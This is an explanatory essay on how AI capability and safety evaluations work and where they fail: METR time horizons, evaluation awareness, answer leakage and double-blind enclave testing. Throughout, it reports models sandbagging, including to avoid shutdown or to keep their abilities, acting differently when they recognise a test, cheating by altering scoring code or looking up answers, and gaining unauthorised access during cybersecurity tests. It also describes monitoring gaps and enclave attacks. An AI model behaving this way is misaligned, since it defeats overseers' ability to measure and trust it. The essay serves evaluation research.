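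The gap is large, but Naam's ratios probably exaggerate it. If the companies' figures reflect the speed of employees who know the project, METR's factor of 5 to 18 would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also partly infers the METR side of the comparison by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into 80% time horizons, which depend most on the shape of the curve. The remaining gap is consistent with the evidence on messy tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

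### Tasks that need judgment

Developers can train models on millions of coding problems because a program can check whether the code runs. Whether a research idea was worth pursuing is much harder to check automatically. In November, METR added tasks that are hard to check in this way because they matter for whether AI can take over AI research.

In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts of the scores conflict. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The summary line of Faisal's article says that no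 model cleared the bar, but the article then gives the same "borderline above" grade for Claude Opus 5.5.

The grades, which both articles quote from METR, are a better guide than the paraphrases. They show that models improved within a year from plainly inadequate to marginal. METR could have given these grades and still not wanted to use any of the designs, if its bar for a passable design is lower than its bar for one worth running. But the grades are inconsistent with the claim that no model cleared the bar, unless "borderline above" counts as a failure.

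There are too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time from their grades. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks like these are much harder to study and especially hard to quantify. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies only to work that a program can check, and nobody has a comparable figure for work that depends on judgment.

### Ten times longer is not always the same step

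METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 228 tasks and 26 models.

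Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty partly from which models solved it, using item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to separate a question's difficulty from the students' ability. They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for models than a two-minute one. Horizons calculated from the spline also predicted held-back results better than METR's horizons did.

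One possible reason is that people spend much of those extra minutes looking things up, and METR notes that models need to do less of this.

Because of the flat stretch, some of the horizon's rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 may reflect the tasks more than the models. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about four doublings. Roughly three of them fall below 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time. This objection doesn't apply to growth since then, which has taken place above 30 minutes, where each doubling of task time again adds roughly the same difficulty. But METR also has the fewest tasks in that range, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots that let readers check the relationship between time and difficulty as METR adds longer tasks.

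### When the human times are wrong

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Random variation in the times widened the models' intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error would matter much more. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than average, by an amount typical of the differences between individuals, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

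Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times should be 2.3 times longer, a model with a 10-hour horizon would have a 23-hour one, and a later model with a 20-hour horizon would have a 46-hour one. The later horizon is still twice the earlier one, so the doubling time stays the same. The chart is therefore a more reliable measure of the pace of progress than of what any one model can do.

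METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which introduces another error. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the two sets that contain nearly all the tasks longer than a minute. If half the people finish a task in four hours and the other half give up after six, four hours understates how long the task takes. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background that professionals bring to their own work. Which error is larger depends on whether the reader has a newcomer or an experienced employee in mind.

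An error in the human times doesn't change the doubling time if it affects short and long tasks alike, but other errors can. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the longest human times would be too short compared with the rest, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using OpenAI's labels for how long each bug would take to fix. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the labels, which assume an engineer who knows the code, underestimate the time most for easy bugs. That would make early models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast.

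The estimated horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

### Why there are so few long tasks

The simplest way to narrow the wide intervals would be to add more long tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours of work. If METR wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task and half of all attempts fail, it needs six people to work for a week each, or 240 hours in total, assuming failures take as long as successes. Ten such tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human attempts in the original study. According to a comment under the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete timings for the original tasks had already taken several researcher-years.

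METR has therefore relied more and more on estimates, either from experts or from the time its own checkers took to test a task. In the January 2026 set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, according to a note METR published in March. In the November set, most of the human times are estimates. The errors that ErnestScribbler studied are therefore likely to be larger for long tasks than for short ones, and an error that grows with task length can also distort the doubling time.

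It is also unclear whether very long tasks exist. METR counts a task only if it is one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody would split the debugging of one failing test among five people, but a team can easily divide a month-long software project, and nearly always divides one that would take a single person years. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a week or two, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others.

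Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from an understanding of the whole project that no list of subtasks can convey. Dividing a six-month project into subtasks that workers could do without that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. A project that ten people could finish in a week would then count as a one-week task, even if one person would need two months.

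### Runs that cheat and tasks that leak

With so few long tasks, a handful of runs can change a leading model's horizon, so it matters how METR treats a model that passes without doing the work, for instance by altering the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and its staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. In the invented example, changing two passes to failures cut the horizon by more than a third. The published figure therefore depends on what the reviewers count as cheating, and any cheating they miss makes the model look more capable. METR also tries to prevent cheating, and the tasks it rewrote or dropped in January 2026 included some that were easy to cheat on.

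To protect its private tasks, METR runs open models only through hosting companies that agree to keep no record of what it sends them. For closed models it has to rely on the terms of access, much as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath.

A developer could also raise its model's horizon without seeing any private task, by training it on the same kinds of problem. When *How to game the METR plot* was written, only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and the post notes that most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Companies can buy or generate large numbers of similar problems, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon. The post doesn't accuse developers of doing this to improve their results on the chart. They have commercial reasons to train models in the same skills, and OpenAI has said that it does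 so for its coding models.

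## Models that recognise a test or look up its answers

A benchmark score is useful only if the model behaves on the test roughly as it would for a user. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave a reason to doubt that models do. Meta's model, Muse Spark, showed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness.

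A model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway, which leaves its score unchanged, or it may behave differently, for example by getting answers wrong on purpose. A model with web access can find a test's answers online whether or not it has recognised the test.

### Suspicion in written reasoning

Muse Spark writes out its reasoning before it answers. Meta had another language model read this reasoning and mark any suggestion, however vague, that Muse Spark might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Meta calls any such suggestion "suspicion" and uses "recognition" only for a clear statement.

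| Test | Availability | Suspicion | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Public | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| DeceptionBench, multi-turn | Public | 35.6% | 12.9% |
| ImpossibleBench | Public | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| AbstentionBench | Public | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Public | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| IHEval | Public | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Underspecified Intent | Internal | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Underlying User Intent | Internal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
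| Sycophancy | Internal | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The 19.8% and 2.0% come from the report's summary. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which fit the results in the table better.

Much of the gap comes from the two versions of DeceptionBench, which press the model to lie. The other four public tests average 8.6%. Meta's internal tests cover vague requests and flattery, which are much more like everyday conversation. Meta suggests that Muse Spark may have learned about the public tests during training, or that the internal tests may have seemed more realistic. The comparison can't separate these explanations because Meta didn't compare published and unpublished versions of the same test.

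Other results in the report suggest that a model rarely suspects a test just because the test is public. Meta found suspicion in only 0.9% of the biology samples and 2.1% of the chemistry samples from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Meta was looking for suspicion of a capability test here, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those for alignment tests, but they are more relevant to interpreting capability scores.

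### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so Meta treats its figures as a lower bound on recognition. When Meta asked Muse Spark whether a task was part of a safety or alignment test, the model said yes for 33% of the chemical and biological tasks. Across all the safety tasks in this check, the rate was 43% for Muse Spark, 44% for GPT-5.4 and 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A high rate could partly reflect a tendency to answer yes, because a model that called every task a test would score 100%.

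Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *EvalDetectBench* by including real conversations. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked up to five questions about each. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

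Even 0.89 is consistent with a model that flags about 80% of tests but also 20% of real conversations. If such a model behaved differently whenever it suspected a test, it would do so in a fifth of real conversations. Asking a model whether it is being tested may also make it more suspicious, so Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted.

Researchers can look inside open models for signs that they recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found such signs in all of their internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text). In the Olmo family, the signs were present before the developers trained the models to act as assistants. Models may therefore learn what tests look like just from the large amounts of text they are first trained on.

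### When recognition changes the result

Meta compared Muse Spark's results on samples where it wrote about being tested with its results on the rest. The difference was statistically significant on three of ten alignment tests. On AbstentionBench, where the right response is to admit that a question can't be answered, Muse Spark did so in 82% of the samples where it wrote about being tested and 57% of the others. On CharXiv Missing Images, which asks about charts that aren't there, it made up an answer in 14% of the samples where it wrote about being tested and 32% of the others.

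Even if suspicion caused all of these differences, it would hardly change the overall scores. Muse Spark showed suspicion in only 8.5% of AbstentionBench samples, and 8.5% of a 26-point difference is about 2 points. Suspicion may not be the cause, because a model that notices a missing chart is likely both to suspect a trick and to avoid making up an answer. But if Muse Spark recognised some of the other samples as tests without saying so, the comparison would understate the effect.

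Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause and effect. Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness made models do more covert harm and adding it made them do less. These results show that recognising a test can make a model look better behaved, but not that it changes scores in mathematics or programming.

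The main worry about capability scores is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model might sandbag if showing a dangerous skill would lead its developer to restrict it. Meta first checked whether models could sandbag on request. It told them to fail chemical and biological questions but answer general ones normally. Muse Spark's score on the dangerous subjects fell by 32 points and GPT-5.4's by 41, while their general scores moved by half a point or less. Claude Opus 4.6's score on the dangerous subjects fell by only 3 points, perhaps because it wouldn't follow the instruction.

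Meta then stopped asking Muse Spark to fail and instead warned it about the possible consequences of a high score. The strongest warning was that models above a safe level of ability would be shut down. Scores fell by 2 to 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant on only two of the six sets of questions. Some of the drop may have come from caution about a subject that the warnings had described as dangerous. But 37% of Muse Spark's previously correct answers became wrong when its reasoning included both a reaction to the pressure and a specific plan to seem less capable, compared with 8% when it included only the reaction.

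According to Meta, Muse Spark underperformed at a rate of 32% in Apollo's tests when the task explained how scores would affect deployment, even though nobody had given the model a goal to protect. Apollo says it can't tell from these results whether evaluation awareness played a part. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists evidence of sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

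In the clearest of these cases, the test gave the model an explicit reason to fail, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't do. Meta also found that Muse Spark's normal scores on the chemical and biological tests were about what its other abilities would predict. That makes a large hidden drop unlikely, but a drop of 2 or 3 points wouldn't be noticeable.

### Answers found on the web

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that it was being tested. The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research.

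An agent can also come across the answers while doing normal research. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. In one case, while working on a medical exam question, it opened a study-help page containing the question and the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and gave the published answer.

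On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found pages that revealed the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%), and it answered 95% of those correctly. It also did well on the rest, so leaving out the 507 questions lowers its score only modestly, from 87.3% to about 84.9%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 with no sign of leakage, a difference of 4 points. But they detected a revealed answer for only three questions, so those answers can have added at most 2 points. Most of the other 69 were flagged because search results pointed to a site likely to host test questions. These 69 may have been easier than the 77.

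A model that finds a test's answers online doesn't always need them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

The rates are much lower in technical tests. Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found that models had succeeded by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Three of the four Cybench cases involved GPT-5, and one involved o3.

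Those logs date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may look for shortcuts more often. The UK's AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. Searching for solutions online was a common method, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Why a private test can still look like a test

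A private test set keeps a model from memorising the questions, but their style can still show the model that it is being tested. A multiple-choice exam question or a contrived crisis at an invented company looks like a test even if nobody has published it. Apollo's tests of Muse Spark were internal, yet Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often named organisations such as Apollo in its reasoning. Apollo has published research on similar scenarios since 2024, so the model may have learned their style without seeing these particular tests.

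Secrecy prevents lookups if the answers exist nowhere else. But SWE-bench Pro's held-out split comes from open-source projects, so an agent with web access might find a fix without recognising that it belongs to a test. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Valyu, a research agent that seems to search selected sources such as medical journals. Valyu opened no pages with answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from journal articles.

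Realistic tasks remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, it almost always chose practical work over testing. When they asked where the same tasks came from, it identified the source as a test about 90% of the time. These are two of the most realistic benchmarks, so realism helps only in part. Realistic tasks are also expensive because they often need expert graders, as GDPval's do.

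### What a test loses without the web

Cutting off the web prevents lookups completely, but it means testing a weaker system than the one people use. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, Tongyi Deep Research scored 40.6% with web search and 28.5% without. Wang and colleagues detected a revealed answer for fewer than 1% of the 2,450 questions, so nearly all of that 12-point gain probably came from legitimate research. Removing the web would therefore have eliminated an error of at most 1 point while hiding a much larger real ability.

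How much blocking internet access limits a model depends on the task. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that models in its tests mostly used the internet to install software. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets models in cybersecurity tests install software and visit approved sites. It also tells models more clearly what they may look up. Its earlier instructions for Cybench hadn't forbidden searching for solutions, so the models that found them hadn't broken any rule.

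AISI sometimes allows internet access during tests because a human attacker would have it, but this also risks letting data out. In July 2026, it detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, an anonymity network, during a test with open internet access and the developers' usual safety filters switched off.

A compromise is to block only the sites that host answers. But Wang and colleagues found answers on forums and exam-preparation sites as well as in dataset collections, so any blocklist will miss some. They would prefer every agent to search the same closed collection of documents. This makes comparisons fairer, but somebody has to build the collection, and a score on it doesn't show how well an agent handles the open web.

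### Reading transcripts and comparing with ordinary use

Testers can leave web access on and read transcripts of what the model did. CAISI, like METR, uses AI models to flag suspicious runs for people to check. These models flagged runs more reliably when CAISI gave them the intended solution. The checking takes staff time, and publishing the transcripts for outsiders to check would reveal the test items.

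Transcripts are better evidence of a lookup than of recognition or sandbagging, because they record each web page a model visits but not thoughts it leaves unwritten. When Meta told Muse Spark to fail on purpose and not to write about the plan, it still caught 91–94% of the failures from the model's reasoning, with false alarms below 5%. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Outsiders may not see the reasoning at all. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who tested for sabotage at AISI, had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Commercial research agents typically show only a summary and the pages they visited.

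The most direct way to check whether a model recognises a test is to compare its test results with its results in ordinary use. A simple comparison can mislead because real tasks also differ from tests in difficulty and clarity, as they did when Naam compared METR's time horizons with employees' work. OpenAI researchers have tried to make tests more like ordinary use by taking a real conversation, deleting the last answer and having a new model write it. Most real requests have no answer key, so this method is better suited to studying behaviour than to scoring ability. It also requires users' private conversations, which outside testers rarely have.

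Even these replayed conversations may not seem natural to the model. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with earlier models from the same family, which a company testing its first model doesn't have.

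## The double-blind test of a Gemini model

To test a closed model with private questions, a tester has to send them to its owner's servers as readable text. The tester could instead ask for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and run the model privately. But the weights are the company's most valuable property, and a copy could be stolen or passed on. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

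In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this choice. Google placed a Gemini model in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read, and outside evaluators sent their questions into the same enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test double-blind because Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

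Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded that January, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

### How a computer proves what it is running

The operator of an ordinary cloud computer can read its memory or run a different program from the one the customer asked for. An enclave guards against the first risk by encrypting everything it holds in memory. The processor creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software can read the key.

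Remote attestation guards against the second risk by giving people elsewhere cryptographic proof of which software is running. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check those signatures.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all.
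3. The chip signs a report of the hashes. The report includes a random number that the user has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends data only if everything matches.

A matching hash doesn't show what the software does. To learn that, the user needs the source code and a "reproducible build", meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash. Without a reproducible build, the user knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which program it is.

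### Approving code with parts blacked out

Attestation lets two people who distrust each other compute something together. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both read a short program that compares two numbers and then deletes them, confirm that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

A model test is harder because the code may be secret too. Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it analyses the answers. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. A companion program checks that the hidden parts use only these functions, so the other side can approve the code without reading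 all of it.

Before a run, one side launches the enclave and pays for it, which lets that side switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege. Both sides check the attestation. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can test them with a fake model and fake questions. Each side then uploads its real material and reviews the other's code. The run starts only after both approve, and they decide in advance who will receive the results.

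Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenMined had rehearsed this process in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used public stand-ins for the secret material, with OpenAI's old GPT-2 model in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. With everyone on the same call, the rehearsal took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

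### What AVERI tested, and what it published

The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest and fastest model in a family that Google had released the year before. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They were meant to get the model to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to get it to produce content harmful in that country.

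AVERI's pilot report, by Carly Tryens, describes AVERI's part in the test. According to the summary of that report in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the test ran in July and August. Only AVERI could decrypt the responses, and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures.

Neither evaluator published a score. The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues also omits the number of prompts, the cost and the preparation time. AVERI probably used far fewer prompts than the full benchmark, which has over 24,000, according to MLCommons. The benchmark normally uses a group of AI models to grade responses. At two minutes per response, a person would need 800 hours to grade 24,000.

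The technical report puts the slowdown from encryption at less than 5%, but this figure comes from earlier measurements of NVIDIA's chips, not from the pilot. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review. Without a published timetable or budget, another institute can't tell whether it has the time and money to do the same.

AVERI took no payment for the work. MINT Lab says it refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. The technical report is less independent, since half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, but it openly describes what went wrong.

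### Google's part in guaranteeing the secrecy

The most serious gap is in the code that ran Gemini. Rebuilding it entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work, so some of Google's own functions remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this, but the case for trusting hidden code depends on knowing that it uses only harmless functions, and AVERI had no assurance that these were harmless. Google's model server did communicate with the rest of the enclave through connections inside the machine, which should have kept the hidden code off the network if the surrounding software enforced the restriction.

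AVERI also couldn't independently confirm that the enclave's operating system matched its public source code. Outsiders have validated Google's process for building the system, but they can't reproduce an individual build because Google's private signing keys go into it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Ideally, each side would check the chip's signature itself, but in the pilot AVERI relied partly on Google to confirm that Google's cloud was running the right software.

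The hardware is another weak point. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave, but an attack called TEE.fail had already cast doubt on this. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The pilot used Intel's and NVIDIA's. The attack can also extract the keys that sign attestation reports. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

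TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most attackers but not the owner of the data centre. Google owned the data centre in this test, so it could in principle have read the prompts without any chip maker's help.

There is no sign that Google tampered with its own servers, and it had little reason to do so over a small, unpublished test of an old model. In ordinary testing, a more likely failure is that prompts accidentally end up in a log and later in training data. The enclave protects well against that. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 rehearsal did with Microsoft's, would reduce the reliance on Google. But Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.

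### Whether the sealed model is the public one

Attestation identified the software in the enclave, but Google supplied the weights, and the technical report describes no check that Google's customers use the same ones. The concern is realistic because the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena in 2025 was not the one it released.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that, after an audit, the company also use an enclave to run the model for its users. Each user would then receive proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. An easier check would be to send the same harmless prompts to the sealed model and the public service and compare the answers. This could expose a completely different model, but probably not a slightly altered one.

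The model in the enclave and the public chatbot could behave differently even with identical weights. A public chatbot may have filters that block dangerous requests and standing instructions from the company. If the enclave contained only the model, the results could make the product look less safe than it is.

### What the results give away

A single total score reveals very little about the questions. A test of 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible totals, so the score carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001), about as much information as two random letters. But a company that can repeat the test may tune its model to the score without seeing the questions, as Baidu's team could on ImageNet without seeing the hidden labels.

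If Google learned from a detailed report that its model gave dangerous advice when users presented a request as fiction, it could write thousands of similar prompts and train on them. The model might become safer, which is the purpose of a safety test, but its next score on the same test prompts would partly reflect that training.

Information about the model can also leak. In the pilot, the evaluator received only the model's answers, as any customer would. Some safety tests require access to a model's internal computations, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes controlling the release of this data to limit how much an evaluator could learn about the company's secrets.

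### Agents and larger models

An enclave is easiest to seal when the model only reads a question and writes an answer. Agents are harder because they search the web and install software. An open connection could leak the questions, and even a search query made in good faith may contain much of the question. The alternative is to put the tools inside the enclave. For coding tasks, a stock of ready-made software packages might be enough, but both sides would have to review or trust all the code. A test of web research would need a sealed copy of part of the web.

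Model size is another obstacle. The pilot ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would need at least 25 such chips. Trask and colleagues next want to link many chips by encrypted connections, but Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

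Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could make tests of dangerous models safer. They write that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, because the machine computes the hashes as the software loads. They also warn that an administrator who can log in could change the code after the enclave has sent its signed hash, and a model that gained the same access might be able to do so.

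### What encryption can't fix in a test

AILuminate's prompts have limits that secrecy doesn't remove. MLCommons cautions that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so they differ from many real requests. The test omits some important hazards, and its results vary considerably with the choice of prompts. MLCommons has also published 1,200 sample prompts, which developers can use to practise the format.

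Sealing a test can also make its faults harder to find. In the double-blind pilot, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, so it couldn't point out an ambiguous question or an unfair grade. OpenAI could do so with FrontierMath. A second evaluator could regrade a sample of the responses, but this would expose the prompts to more people.

### Compared with a promise not to keep logs

Private prompts are usually protected by a no-logging agreement, in which the company promises not to keep a record of them. Isaac and colleagues say that such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential", and they cite no case in which one failed. But an outsider would be unlikely to find out about a failure. If an engineer left a log switched on by mistake, the evaluator would see the same answers as before, and the company might not notice either. Promises not to train on a test, such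 as the one OpenAI made about FrontierMath, are similarly hard for an outsider to check. With an enclave, the evaluator can check much of the arrangement before sending any prompts.

A no-logging agreement has the advantage of working with models of any size and with agents that use the web, and it doesn't require anyone to review the company's code. It can also forbid the company to do things that an enclave can't prevent, such as tampering with the hardware or supplying different weights from the ones it sells. The pilot needed legal agreements anyway.

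Whether an enclave is worth the extra work therefore depends on how much harm a leak would do. MathArena easily replaces its ArXivMath questions every month, so a leak would do little lasting damage. A set of biological weapons questions that took specialists a year to write, and that could itself help an attacker, would justify weeks of code review.

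## Outside reviewers and the access they get

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot had only a customer's access to the model. That is enough to check a score, but not a company's claim that its models are too weak to be dangerous, because the claim may also depend on unreleased models or on failures that only the company's staff have seen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give a few outsiders much deeper access.

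### What each kind of access can check

| Access | Claims an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How well the model that customers use does on a test | Abilities that filters block, and models used only inside the company |
| Early access | The same, before release | Whether the company changes the model afterwards |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters | Whether the model is holding back |
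| Reasoning and transcripts | Whether the model cheated, looked up answers or wrote about being tested | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | Evidence the company left out |
| Staff and internal systems | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Outside testers cannot discover some facts, however good their tests are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester using the public chatbot in those months could not have found it, and the information came from Anthropic's own report.

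People who test a model for dangerous skills need a version without the usual safeguards, or they may measure the safeguards instead of the model. Removing the safeguards also makes accidents more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

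The same episode shows the value of sharing transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

### METR's review of a risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. The new rating covered models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

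Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident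 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This reason for agreeing depends heavily on capability tests, and METR had already found Mythos 5 hard to test. Before the model's release in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. If a model fails tasks easier than the dangerous one, testers can be fairly sure it would fail the dangerous one too. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound.

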